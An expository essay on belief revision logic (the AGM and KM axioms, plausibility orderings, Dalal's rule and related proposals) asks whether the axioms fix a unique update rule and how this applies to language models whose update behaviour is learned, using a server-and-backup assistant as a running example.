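# Do axioms of belief revision determine a single update rule for an AI system, and what fails when the rule is learned?

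## Beliefs, inputs and what it means for axioms to fix one rule

Belief revision is a branch of logic and computer science that studies how an agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information, especially information that contradicts what it already believes. Suppose an assistant looks after a company's computers. It believes p, that the main server is up, and q, that the backup is current. A technician then tells it that p is false and that the server has been down all along. The assistant has to give up p, but it may keep q, since the backup can be current even if the server is down. It may also drop q and hold no view on the backup. Or it may come to believe that q is false, perhaps because it believed the backup was current only while the server was running. All three responses are consistent with the news, and logic alone does not determine which one the assistant should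 choose.

Belief revision theory tries to narrow such choices with axioms, or postulates, which are general conditions that every acceptable rule of belief change must meet. These include accepting the new information, staying consistent and giving up no more than necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces the field to two sources. One is the work of computer scientists such as Jon Doyle, whose 1979 truth maintenance system recorded a program's reasons for its beliefs. The other is a series of studies from the 1970s in which the philosopher Isaac Levi posed many of the field's central problems. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) then supplied, in *On the logic of theory change*, the framework that still dominates the subject, called AGM after their initials.

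### Worlds, belief sets and three kinds of change

A possible world is one complete assignment of true or false to every basic statement in the language. If the only basic statements are p and q, there are four worlds: both true, only p true, only q true, and neither true. A belief set K contains everything an agent believes and is closed under logical consequence, so K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all statements that follow from K. The assistant starts with K = Cn({p, q}), which also contains weaker statements such as "p or q" and "p if and only if q". The set of worlds the agent has not ruled out carries the same information as its belief set, and the larger this set of worlds is, the fewer beliefs the agent has. For the assistant, it contains only the world where p and q are both true.

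No real agent draws every consequence of what it believes. Levi responded by treating a belief set as what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has worked out the consequences. This idealisation keeps the logic simple but makes it less realistic.

The input is the statement the agent is asked to incorporate, here ¬p ("not p"). It corrects a mistake about a world that has stayed the same. A message that the server had just gone down would report a change in the world, which a different set of axioms covers.

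AGM distinguishes three operations on a belief set:

- Expansion adds a statement α and removes nothing, so K + α = Cn(K ∪ {α}). In terms of worlds, the agent strikes out those where α is false. If the assistant expanded by ¬p it would strike out its only remaining world, and since everything follows from a contradiction it would then believe every statement in the language.
- Contraction, K ÷ α, gives up α without adopting its negation. The agent readmits at least one world where α is false.
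- Revision, K ∗ α, takes in α and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of contraction and expansion: K ∗ α = (K ÷ ¬α) + α. The agent first gives up the negation of the input, then adds the input. The order matters because classical logic has only one inconsistent belief set, the whole language. If an assistant that believes p added ¬p first, it would end up believing every sentence, and contracting afterwards could not recover which ones it believed before.

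The identity shows that the choice in the server case is how to give up p, which the assistant must do to accept ¬p without contradiction. It can do this in three ways.

| Worlds the assistant readmits | Strongest belief left after giving up p | Result after adding ¬p |
|---|---|---|
| q alone true | q | keeps q |
| neither true | p if and only if q | believes ¬q |
| both of these | if p then q | no view on q |

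The expansion step involves no choice, so the differences between the final results all come from the contraction. Doyle (1992) explains in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* that expansion has a natural definition, whereas contraction and revision have "no single natural definitions", because there are usually several ways to give up a belief and often no largest set of beliefs that survives. The assistant could keep all the consequences of q, or all the consequences of "p if and only if q". Neither set contains the other, and adding anything else from K to either one would bring p back.

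A strict reading of "give up no more than necessary" would therefore exclude the third row of the table but still allow the other two. It would also be too strict, because the agent would always readmit exactly one world and, after an input that contradicts its beliefs, would have only that world left. It would then hold an opinion on every question the language can express, however little it knew before. Alchourrón and colleagues avoided this by letting the agent select several of the largest sets of beliefs it could keep and retain only what they have in common. This construction, called partial meet contraction, allows all three rows.

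### Existence, representation and uniqueness

People often confuse three questions about a set of axioms: whether any rule satisfies them, what all such rules look like, and whether there is only one.

A rule can satisfy the axioms and still be a poor way to revise beliefs. Suppose an agent adds any input that is consistent with its beliefs and, when an input contradicts them, discards everything except the input and its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this rule satisfies the AGM axioms for revision. An assistant that followed it would forget the state of the backup on hearing about the server, along with anything it knew about payroll. In other cases, no rule satisfies all the conditions we might want. Gärdenfors considered belief sets that contain conditionals, where the agent believes "if p then q" exactly when it would believe q after revising by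 p. In 1986 he proved that this condition, known as the Ramsey test, is incompatible with a set of plausible axioms for revision.

A representation theorem proves that the rules satisfying some axioms are exactly those built in a stated way. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) gives a current version for the eight AGM axioms. A revision rule satisfies them if and only if, for each belief set, some plausibility ordering determines how the rule revises that set. A plausibility ordering ranks all worlds from most to least plausible, ties allowed, with the worlds the agent considers possible at the top. To revise, the agent keeps the most plausible of the worlds where the input is true.

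The theorem matches a class of revision rules with a class of plausibility orderings, but it does not single out one rule or one ordering. In the server case, the world where both statements are true must come first, and the other three can follow in any order, with ties allowed. That gives thirteen orderings, each of which yields a different revision rule for this one belief set. Five of them rank "q alone true" above "neither true", so the assistant keeps q when it learns that p is false. Five rank the two worlds the other way round, so it comes to believe ¬q. The remaining three tie them, so it has no view on q.

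The third question, uniqueness, is whether exactly one rule satisfies the axioms, given the agent's present state and the input. AGM does not guarantee this for an agent described only by its belief set, since there are thirteen candidates. Each is a function that returns one definite belief set for each input, but the axioms give no reason to use one function rather than another, so someone has to supply that reason. This is also a practical problem. In *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey for people who build such systems, Almeida and Casals (2026) note that AGM requires a preference structure of this kind but offers limited guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts.

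### What counts as the agent's state

Whether a rule is unique depends on how much the description of the agent includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy (p) and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it (q). Abe holds p and q as separate beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are p and "p if and only if q", from which he derives q. Their belief sets are identical, but when both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms. Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to, and neither has made a mistake.

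Friedman and Halpern conclude in *Belief Revision* that a belief set does not suffice to determine a revision, because many orderings share the same belief set. In their example, an agent believes p and q, then learns only that the two are not both true. The agent will keep whichever one it believes more firmly. They argue that if the language cannot express how firmly an agent holds its beliefs, it is unreasonable to treat revision as a function of the belief set.

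Suppose instead that the state is the ordering itself. The new belief set is then fully determined, because the agent keeps the most plausible worlds that satisfy the input. But if the technician speaks again, the agent needs a new ordering for the second revision, and the AGM construction returns only a revised belief set. The agent therefore needs a further rule that turns old orderings into new ones, and whether that rule is unique is a separate question. A probability distribution over the worlds is a richer state than an ordering, and Bayes' rule fixes the whole new distribution whenever the input had a probability above zero.

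Uniqueness can also be trivial. Friedman and Halpern read a proposal by Daniel Lehmann as taking the agent's state to be the full sequence of inputs it has received. The rule for changing that state is then always to append the latest input. This doesn't settle how the agent's beliefs change, because that depends on the function that derives current beliefs from the sequence. A claim that some axioms fix one rule is therefore informative only if it specifies what the state contains and how beliefs are derived from it.

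### Specified rules and learned rules

Everything so far concerns specified rules, which are rules of belief change written down by a designer. Almeida and Casals describe AGM operations as black boxes whose behaviour theorists lay down first and programmers may then implement however they like. A learned rule exists only as the behaviour of a trained system. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, will respond in some way to the news that the server is down, but nobody has written down how. Training has already fixed some behaviour, so the pressing question for such a system is whether that behaviour falls within the class the axioms describe.

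Applying the axioms to an AI system presupposes that the system has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, propose a behavioural test that infers a single hidden degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and checks whether it predicts how the model will respond to new prompts. They find that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. This supports talking about a model's beliefs, but it does not show that those beliefs change in any orderly way.

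Like Abe and Bob, trained systems can give the same answer now but different answers after new evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, using a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer who initially considers every bias equally likely, and has seen k heads in n tosses, gives the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 0.5, but one more head raises the first estimate to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. The researchers call the prediction the belief's content, and the belief's weight is the number of new tosses the prediction counts for.

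To measure the weight a model gave earlier tosses, they varied the starting proportion of heads, appended m new tosses, and estimated how strongly the model's final prediction followed the old proportion (a slope a) and the new one (a slope S). The weight is m × a/S, which for an ideal observer equals the number of tosses already seen. With 64 earlier tosses, the weight ranged across the nine models from 20 to 53 when they read the full record, and from 9 to 151 when they read a summary of the counts. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the text, the weight was 58 to 67 for both the full record and the summary.

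The test covered only one coin and one number, and ordinary factual beliefs may behave differently. Still, the result is evidence against identifying a model's state with its current answers. Li and colleagues instead identify a state by its responses to future inputs, which are the only part of a learned rule that an outsider can observe directly.

Beliefs can also differ in where they are stored. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) distinguishes three places in a language model: the weights (numerical parameters set in training), the context (the text the model reads while it works), and an external memory, such as a database or a file. The boundaries are partly conventional. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) groups the model's temporary internal states with its weights and separates both from external stores.

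The assistant's belief that the server is up could be stored in any of the three, and each allows a different kind of change. External memory best suits a specified rule. As *Deep Research* (2025) explains, systems change such a memory through explicit operations on the stored data, so a designer can decide in advance what happens to the backup record when the server record changes. In the context, the new message is usually added to the earlier text without erasing it. The state is then the sequence of inputs, much as in Lehmann's arrangement, and a learned function derives the beliefs from it.

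Weights are a mixed case. Engineers specify exactly how to change them, whether by further training or by editing particular facts, but only as arithmetic on parameters. They have to find out afterwards what that arithmetic does to the model's belief about the backup. Researchers have nonetheless often presented such editing as belief revision, a framing that *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) describes as theoretically shaky.

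The three places also interact. A record in external memory affects an answer only once the system retrieves it into the context. So even if the rule for updating the database is perfectly specified, a learned rule still processes the result before the user sees an answer.

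## The AGM axioms for revising beliefs about an unchanged world

The AGM axioms cover a single revision, in which an agent with belief set K receives an input α and adopts a new belief set K ∗ α. Six of the axioms concern one input at a time. The other two connect the agent's responses to different inputs and make those responses fit a plausibility ordering.

### The eight axioms

Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, numbers the axioms K∗1 to K∗8. The table uses their usual names, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

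| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K∗1 Closure | K ∗ α = Cn(K ∗ α) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| K∗2 Success | α ∈ K ∗ α | The agent believes the input. |
| K∗3 Inclusion | K ∗ α ⊆ K + α | The agent adds nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and the input. |
| K∗4 Vacuity | If ¬α ∉ K, then K + α ⊆ K ∗ α | If the input is compatible with its old beliefs, the agent keeps them all. |
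| K∗5 Consistency | If α is consistent, so is K ∗ α | The agent contradicts itself only if the input does. |
| K∗6 Extensionality | If α and β are logically equivalent, K ∗ α = K ∗ β | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
| K∗7 Superexpansion | K ∗ (α ∧ β) ⊆ (K ∗ α) + β | Revising by "α and β" yields nothing beyond revising by α and then adding β. |
| K∗8 Subexpansion | If ¬β ∉ K ∗ α, then (K ∗ α) + β ⊆ K ∗ (α ∧ β) | If β is compatible with the result of revising by α, revising by "α and β" yields no less either. |

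If the input α is consistent with K, Inclusion and Vacuity together require that K ∗ α = K + α, so the agent only rules out the worlds where α is false. If α contradicts K, Vacuity does not apply, and Inclusion imposes no constraint because K + α is the whole language. AGM therefore leaves agents free to differ only in how they respond to inputs that contradict their beliefs.

Superexpansion and Subexpansion restrict that freedom by linking one response to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an equivalent condition, due to Hans Rott, that is easier to apply. Given the first six axioms, K∗7 and K∗8 both hold exactly when K ∗ (α ∨ β) is always K ∗ α, K ∗ β, or the set of beliefs common to both. Suppose the assistant would keep q (the backup is current) on learning that the server is down, and would keep p (the server is up) on learning that the backup is out of date. It then learns only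 that at least one of p and q is false. It may conclude that only p is false, that only q is false, or that exactly one of them is false without knowing which, but it may not conclude that both are false.

### The ordering theorem

The representation theorem for these eight axioms comes from work by Adam Grove in 1988 and by Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon in 1991. A plausibility ordering is faithful to a consistent belief set K if its most plausible worlds are exactly those where everything in K is true. In a language with finitely many basic statements, a revision rule satisfies K∗1 to K∗8 exactly when it gives each belief set a faithful ordering ≤ and sets [K ∗ α] = min([α], ≤) for every input α. Here [K ∗ α] is the set of worlds left after revision, [α] is the set of worlds where α is true, and min([α], ≤) is the set of the most plausible worlds in [α]. Grove pictured the ordering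 as concentric spheres around the worlds of K. The agent moves outwards to the first sphere containing a world where α is true, and keeps the α-worlds in that sphere.

One half of the proof shows that any such ordering yields a rule that satisfies the axioms. Closure holds because a set of worlds always determines a logically closed belief set. Success holds because the agent selects only α-worlds, and Consistency because a finite, non-empty set of ranked worlds has a most plausible member. Extensionality holds because equivalent inputs are true in the same worlds. The worlds of K are at the top of the ordering, so if some of them satisfy α, the agent keeps exactly those, as Inclusion and Vacuity require. For the last two axioms, K∗7 and K∗8, suppose some of the most plausible α-worlds also satisfy β. No world satisfying both α and β can rank above them, and any that ranks level with them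 is also among the most plausible α-worlds. So revising by α ∧ β gives the same worlds as revising by α and then removing those where β is false. If none of the most plausible α-worlds satisfies β, then (K ∗ α) + β is the whole language, so K∗7 holds trivially and K∗8 does not apply.

The other half recovers an ordering from the agent's responses. In a finite language, for any two worlds u and v, some sentence is true in those two and no others. When the agent revises K by that sentence, Success and Consistency ensure that u, v, or both remain possible. The ordering ranks u at least as high as v whenever u remains possible.

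This compares every pair of worlds, but the comparisons must also be transitive to form an ordering. Suppose u ranks at least as high as v, and v at least as high as w. When the agent revises K by the sentence true in exactly these three worlds, at least one of them survives. By K∗7 and K∗8, if any member of a pair survives this revision, the survivors within the pair are the same as when the agent revises by the pair's own sentence. So if w survives, v does too, and if v survives, u does too. Therefore u survives in every case. It then also survives when the agent revises by the sentence true in exactly u and w, so u ranks at least as high as w.

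The same comparison between a larger input and a pair shows that the worlds of K ∗ α are exactly the most plausible α-worlds. The ordering is faithful because Inclusion and Vacuity require that revising by a tautology leave K unchanged, so the worlds of K are the most plausible overall.

### How many rules remain

In the server case, where K = Cn({p, q}), Success excludes the two worlds where p is true, and Consistency requires at least one of the other two to remain. Each of the three responses the assistant began with comes from some faithful ordering, so AGM permits all three.

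The two supplementary axioms, K∗7 and K∗8, do narrow the choice of a whole rule. Seven consistent inputs contradict this K (counting equivalent ones once), one for each non-empty set of the three worlds other than "both true". For each input, the first six axioms let the agent keep any non-empty subset of the worlds where the input is true. That gives one option for each of the three inputs true in a single world, three for each of the three true in two worlds, and seven for the one true in all three, or 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 rules. K∗7 and K∗8 leave only the thirteen that come from orderings of the three worlds. Six of these orderings have no ties, three have a tie for first place, three have a tie for last place, and one ranks all three worlds equally.

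Each of the thirteen orderings gives a different rule. If two orderings rank a pair of worlds differently, they give different results when the assistant revises by the sentence true in only those two worlds. Three inputs are therefore enough to identify the assistant's ordering: revising by ¬p shows how it ranks "q alone true" against "neither true", revising by ¬q shows how it ranks "p alone true" against "neither true", and revising by "exactly one of p and q is true" shows how it ranks "p alone true" against "q alone true". In an infinite language, there may be no sentence that isolates two worlds, and then different orderings can produce the same rule.

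The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of basic statements. Three basic statements give eight worlds. If the belief set is true in only one of them, seven remain to be ranked, and there are 47,293 ways to do so with ties allowed. With four basic statements, there are about 230 trillion. The number also depends on how much the assistant has ruled out. With two basic statements, an assistant that believed only p would have two worlds to rank and three possible rules. One that had ruled out nothing would have a single possible rule, since no consistent input could contradict its beliefs.

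Gärdenfors described the missing information in terms of beliefs instead of worlds. Some beliefs are more entrenched than others, and an agent gives up the least entrenched first. He suggested that a law of nature should usually be more entrenched than a single fact, because it explains more. A statement cannot be more entrenched than its consequences, and a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. Statements the agent does not believe come at the bottom, and only logical truths come at the top. The agent cannot give up logical truths. When it gives up any other belief α, it keeps a belief β exactly when "α or β" is more entrenched than α.

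The assistant therefore keeps q when it gives up p if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. In terms of worlds, this means that "q alone true" is more plausible than "neither true". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, entrenchment and plausibility orderings generate exactly the same contractions, so switching from one to the other eliminates none of the thirteen rules. Straccia and Casini (2024) reach a similar point from information theory in *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures*. Their agent starts from a probability distribution over worlds and changes its beliefs to minimise surprise. They prove that any rule satisfying AGM fits this description, so minimising surprise selects a rule only once someone has chosen the distribution.

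### Full-meet revision and Dalal's rule

Two well-known rules show how much choice the axioms leave. Full-meet revision, the rule that made the assistant lose its beliefs about payroll, ranks all the worlds outside K as equally plausible, so K ∗ α = Cn({α}) whenever the input contradicts K. Aravanis notes that Rott calls this rule amnesic, and that it also performs poorly when revision is repeated.

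Dalal's rule ranks worlds by their distance from K, which is the smallest number of basic statements on which a world differs from any world of K. Closer worlds are more plausible. This ordering is always faithful, so Dalal's rule also satisfies all eight axioms.

To compare the two, add a third basic statement r, that payroll has run, and let the assistant believe p, q and r.

| Input | Full-meet revision | Dalal's rule |
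|---|---|---|
| p is false | believes only the input and its consequences | also keeps q and r |
| at least one of p and q is false | believes only the input and its consequences | concludes that exactly one is false, and keeps r |
| p and q are both false | believes only the input and its consequences | also keeps r |

Once someone has listed the basic statements, Dalal's rule gives exactly one result for every consistent belief set and input. It does this by adding to AGM both the list and the assumption that every item on it counts equally.

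The list matters because the same worlds can be described in more than one way. Let s be the statement "p if and only if q", so that s is true when the server and the backup are both in order or both at fault. A designer could take p and s as the basic statements and define q from them. The four worlds stay the same, and so does the assistant's belief set, because p and q together are equivalent to p and s together. But the distances between the worlds change.

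| World | Changes, counting p and q | Changes, counting p and s |
|---|---|---|
| p alone true | 1 | 1 |
| q alone true | 1 | 2 |
| neither true | 2 | 1 |

The assistant now concludes that the backup is out of date when it learns that the server is down, whereas it would have kept q if p and q were the basic statements. Abe and Bob differed in the same way, since they held the same beliefs on different grounds. The first list is better if a designer has reason to think that p and q are the independent facts, but that reason comes from knowledge about servers and backups.

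The level of detail in the list also affects the result. Suppose the backup consists of two copies, and the list has a basic statement for each. The assistant believes that the server is up and both copies are current, then learns that either the server is down or both copies are out of date. Under Dalal's rule, it concludes that the server is down, because that takes one change instead of two. If the list had a single basic statement for the whole backup, each explanation would take one change, and the assistant would not favor either.

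### Parikh's relevance axiom

In 1999 Rohit Parikh proposed an axiom that protects unrelated beliefs without counting changes. Suppose K = Cn({χ, ψ}), where χ and ψ share no basic statements, and the input α uses only basic statements from χ's side. Parikh's axiom requires K ∗ α = (Cn(χ) ∘ α) + ψ, where ∘ is a revision rule for χ's side of the language. The agent revises the part of its beliefs that the input concerns and leaves the rest alone.

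This excludes full-meet revision, since news about the server cannot erase beliefs about payroll. In the two-statement case, K divides into p and q, so the assistant must keep q on learning ¬p and p on learning ¬q. "q alone true" and "p alone true" must therefore both rank above "neither true". Either of those two can rank above the other, or they can tie, which leaves three of the thirteen orderings. With three basic statements and a belief set true in one world, the axiom requires one world to rank above another if it departs from K on only some of the statements on which the other does. By direct count, 223 of the 47,293 orderings meet this condition, including Dalal's.

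The axiom leaves open how the agent revises beliefs that do not divide. If the assistant believes only that p and q have the same truth value, no part of that belief concerns p alone, and the axiom does not limit how it responds to an input such as "exactly one of p and q is true". The axiom also depends on the choice of basic statements, as Dalal's rule does. With p and s as the basic statements, K divides into p and s, so the assistant must keep s when it learns ¬p and conclude that the backup is out of date. Parikh's axiom therefore rules out many poor revisions, but only after the designer has identified which facts are independent.

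### Disputes over Success

Some philosophers and logicians object to what the AGM axioms require. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls Success the most controversial of the six basic axioms. An agent that satisfies it must believe whatever it is told, however far-fetched, and if the input is self-contradictory, it must believe every sentence in the language. This objection is weaker if K ∗ α describes what the agent would believe on supposing α, since people can suppose things they would never believe if told.

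In credibility-limited revision, which Hansson and colleagues introduced in 2001, the agent revises K only by inputs that belong to a set of credible inputs, and any other input leaves K unchanged. In David Makinson's earlier variant, screened revision, the agent protects certain core beliefs and rejects any input that contradicts them. An assistant that treated its own monitoring log as core would reject a technician's message that contradicted the log. These proposals leave more to choose than AGM does, because someone has to specify the credible inputs or the core beliefs as well as the plausibility ordering.

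*Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, from April 2026, changes the ordering itself by giving each world a range of ranks instead of a single rank, with 0 the most plausible. On receiving α, the agent keeps every α-world whose range starts at or before the earliest end of any α-world's range. Suppose the assistant believes only that if the server is up, the backup is current, and then learns that the backup is out of date. Vacuity requires it to conclude that the server is down. But if the world where the server is up and the backup is out of date has the range 2 to 3, and the world where the server is down and the backup is out of date has the range 0 to 3, the ranges overlap. The assistant then keeps both worlds and does not conclude that the server is down. Rules of this kind satisfy Success and Consistency but can violate Vacuity and Subexpansion.

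The paper then allows a range to end before it starts, which marks a world as unstable. Some inputs now leave the agent with no worlds, so Consistency fails. The agent can avoid this by ignoring such inputs, but then Success fails. For example, a person who hears that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles would reject the claim by itself, but accept it together with the news that the King had visited a local school. The earlier theory of credibility-limited revision rules this pattern out because it requires every consequence of a credible statement to be credible. The new theory drops that requirement. The paper proves that the rules in one class are exactly AGM revision rules with a suitable credibility filter, so for that class the ordering theorem still describes how the agent revises its beliefs on inputs it accepts.

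### Recovery

Contraction has its own axioms, and the most disputed is Recovery: K ⊆ (K ÷ α) + α. It requires an agent that gives up α and then adds it back to regain everything it believed before. The ordering construction always satisfies Recovery, because the agent gives up α by readmitting some worlds where α is false, and adding α back removes exactly those worlds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a reader who believes, because of a book, that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. On learning that the book is a novel, the reader stops believing that she had any child. The reader then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

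Avoiding Recovery has proved difficult. Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied a contraction called severe withdrawal, in which an agent giving up α keeps only beliefs more entrenched than α. This avoids Recovery, but for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one cannot be given up without the other. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, losing at least one of these beliefs would make her give up the other, even though they are unrelated. The July 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia still lists finding a plausible contraction of belief sets without Recovery as an open problem.

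The dispute matters less for revision. Suppose the assistant ranks "both true" first, "p alone true" second, "q alone true" third and "neither true" last. To give up p, an AGM contraction readmits only "q alone true", so the assistant still believes q. Severe withdrawal also readmits "p alone true", which ranks higher, so the assistant is left with only "p or q". The Levi identity then adds the input ¬p, which rules out "p alone true", so the assistant ends up believing ¬p and q under both methods. This holds in general because any extra worlds that severe withdrawal readmits are ones where the input is false.

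### Languages in which the theorem fails

The proof of the ordering theorem relied on a sentence true in exactly three chosen worlds, and some logical languages have no such sentence. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2025) extends the theorem to every logic that defines consequence by truth in worlds. Rules that satisfy AGM still correspond to comparisons between worlds, but in some of these logics the comparisons can form a cycle.

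Falakh and colleagues use an artificial logic with six worlds as a running example. Three of its sentences are each true in a different pair of the worlds ω0, ω1 and ω2, but no sentence is true in exactly those three. An agent whose current beliefs exclude all three can prefer ω0 to ω1, ω1 to ω2 and ω2 to ω0 without violating an axiom, because no input limits its choice to exactly those three worlds. The same problem arises in Horn logic, a restricted language whose sentences are rules such as "if a and b, then c".

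A language that can express "or" avoids such circles, since joining two of the pair sentences with "or" produces the missing one. Falakh and colleagues characterise exactly which logics guarantee a genuine ordering, and these include every logic with disjunction. For the others, a designer can add an axiom that forbids circles. In languages with infinitely many worlds, there may be no most plausible world that satisfies the input, only an endless series of more plausible ones. The theorem then needs a condition that rules this out.

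### Limits on rational rules

*Belief revision and rational inference* (Freund and Lehmann, 1994) reports that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson thought there was probably no single best way to revise beliefs, and offered the axioms as conditions that any reasonable method should meet. On this view, the thirteen rules in the server case are not a defect in the theory. This answers well the objection that AGM does not select one rule, but it does not show that the axioms allow the right set of rules. According to Freund and Lehmann, the main criticism was that the axioms allow unreasonable revisions, and full-meet revision supports that criticism.

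They also noticed that each axiom involves only one starting belief set. An agent can therefore use one ordering for K and an unrelated ordering for a slightly different set. A language with two basic statements has sixteen belief sets, including the contradictory one, and choosing an ordering separately for each gives about 1.56 billion complete rules. Freund and Lehmann proposed a ninth axiom, K∗9: if K and K′ both contradict α, then K ∗ α = K′ ∗ α. The agent then needs only one background ordering of the four possible worlds, which reduces the number of rules to 75.

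The drawback of K∗9 is that prior beliefs count for less. Two agents who both believe p but disagree about q must agree about q after learning ¬p, so at least one of them gives up its opinion. Freund and Lehmann concede that this conflicts to some degree with keeping as many prior beliefs as possible. They also prove that K∗9 adds no restriction on how an agent revises any single belief set, so all thirteen rules remain available to the assistant.

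One of their examples suggests why the rest would be hard to remove with a general axiom. Someone believes that it will rain in both Paris and Orléans, then learns that the sky over Paris is clear. They could still expect rain in Orléans. But if they assume that a clear sky in Paris normally means a dry day in Orléans, Freund and Lehmann think it more reasonable to expect no rain in either city. The original beliefs included both the forecast for Orléans and the conditional linking the two cities, and the person cannot keep both. Which to give up depends on how closely the weather in Orléans follows the weather in Paris.

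## The axioms for a changing world, and the modal translations

The AGM axioms assume that the world has stayed the same. In 1991 Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed a separate set, called the KM axioms, for inputs that report a change in the world. Logicians call this kind of belief change "update".

### The book and the magazine

Someone believes that either a book or a magazine, but not both, is on the floor of the next room, so two worlds are possible, "book only" and "magazine only". The person then hears that the book is on the floor.

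Suppose the news comes from a colleague who has looked into the room, and nothing there has moved. The news rules out "magazine only", so the person concludes that the magazine is not on the floor. AGM requires this conclusion, because the input is compatible with the old beliefs.

Now suppose that a robot has just gone in and put the book on the floor. If the book was already there, the robot changed nothing and the magazine is still somewhere else. If the magazine was on the floor, both objects are probably there now. The person should believe that the book is on the floor and hold no view on where the magazine is. The sentence is the same in both cases, but the robot's action gives no information about where the magazine was beforehand.

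### The KM axioms and their theorem

Katsuno and Mendelzon wrote their axioms for single sentences. In *The logic of KM belief update*, Giacomo Bonanno (2026) restates them for belief sets, writing K ⋄ α for the result of updating K by α. The table follows his numbering, except that K⋄7 has Katsuno and Mendelzon's original meaning. It assumes that K is consistent.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
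|---|---|---|
| K⋄0 | K ⋄ α = Cn(K ⋄ α) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| K⋄1 | α ∈ K ⋄ α | The agent believes the input. |
| K⋄2 | If α ∈ K, then K ⋄ α = K | News that the agent already believed changes nothing. |
| K⋄3 | K ⋄ α is inconsistent if and only if α is | The agent contradicts itself only if the input does. |
| K⋄4 | If α and β are logically equivalent, K ⋄ α = K ⋄ β | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
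| K⋄5 | K ⋄ (α ∧ β) ⊆ (K ⋄ α) + β | Updating by "α and β" yields nothing beyond updating by α and then adding β. |
| K⋄6 | If β ∈ K ⋄ α and α ∈ K ⋄ β, then K ⋄ α = K ⋄ β | If each input leads the agent to believe the other, both have the same result. |
| K⋄7 | If K is true in only one world, K ⋄ (α ∨ β) ⊆ Cn((K ⋄ α) ∪ (K ⋄ β)) | A world that could result from α, and also from β, could result from "α or β". |
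| K⋄8 | K ⋄ α = the intersection of w ⋄ α over all worlds w of K | The agent updates each of its worlds separately and believes what all the results have in common. |

K⋄0, K⋄1, K⋄3, K⋄4 and K⋄5 match the AGM postulates of Closure, Success, Consistency, Extensionality and Superexpansion, respectively. Inclusion is not on the list, but it follows from these axioms. Any α is equivalent to "⊤ and α", where ⊤ is a tautology, so K⋄5 gives K ⋄ α ⊆ (K ⋄ ⊤) + α. The agent already believes ⊤, so K ⋄ ⊤ = K by K⋄2, and therefore K ⋄ α ⊆ K + α.

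The update axioms do not include Vacuity, which would make the agent keep all its beliefs whenever the input was compatible with them. K⋄2 requires this only when the agent already believed the input. The person with the book and the magazine had no view on whether the book was on the floor, so K⋄2 does not apply and the axioms do not require them to conclude that the magazine is off the floor.

Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem gives each world w its own ordering ≤w, which ranks worlds by how small a change leads to them from w. The world w itself always comes first. The ordering may be partial, which means that it can leave some pairs of worlds uncompared. In a language with finitely many basic statements, a rule satisfies the KM axioms exactly when some such family of orderings gives

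[K ⋄ α] = the union of min([α], ≤w) over all worlds w of K.

The agent takes each world it considers possible, moves it to the closest worlds where the input is true, and takes the union of the results. An AGM agent instead uses a single ordering for its whole belief set. In the robot case, "book only" stays because the input is already true there, while "magazine only" moves to "both". The union contains "book only" and "both", so the person has no view on the magazine.

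Katsuno and Mendelzon also described a stronger kind of update, in which every ordering compares all pairs of worlds. Its axiom K⋄9 replaces K⋄6 and K⋄7, and imposes Subexpansion only on belief sets that are true in exactly one world.

Revising an inconsistent belief set by a consistent input makes it consistent, but updating it does not, because update changes each world the agent considers possible, and an agent with inconsistent beliefs considers no world possible.

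### What the KM axioms leave open

The axioms permit the sensible answer in the robot case but do not require it. From "magazine only", the closest world with the book on the floor could be "both" or "book only", as if the robot had swapped the two objects. They could also tie. If "book only" is closer, update gives the same conclusion as revision. We can exclude that ordering if we know that this robot puts things down without picking others up. Counting changed statements also excludes it, because "both" differs from "magazine only" in one statement and "book only" differs in two. But the count depends on the choice of basic statements, as it did for Dalal's rule.

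With two basic statements, there are four possible worlds, and KM assigns each one an ordering of the other three. Nineteen such orderings give different results, or thirteen if an ordering must compare every pair. The four worlds' orderings together determine how the agent updates all fifteen consistent belief sets, so KM allows 19⁴ = 130,321 update rules, or 13⁴ = 28,561 if every pair must be compared. AGM has a separate ordering for each belief set and allows about 20.8 million rules for the same language.

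The server assistant considers only one world possible, and for such a belief set AGM and the stronger version of KM allow the same thirteen rules. The two kinds of news can still require different rules from the thirteen. If the server has only just failed, a backup that was current a minute ago is presumably still current. If the server was down all along, the nightly backup may never have run. An engineer who used one ordering for both messages would get at least one wrong.

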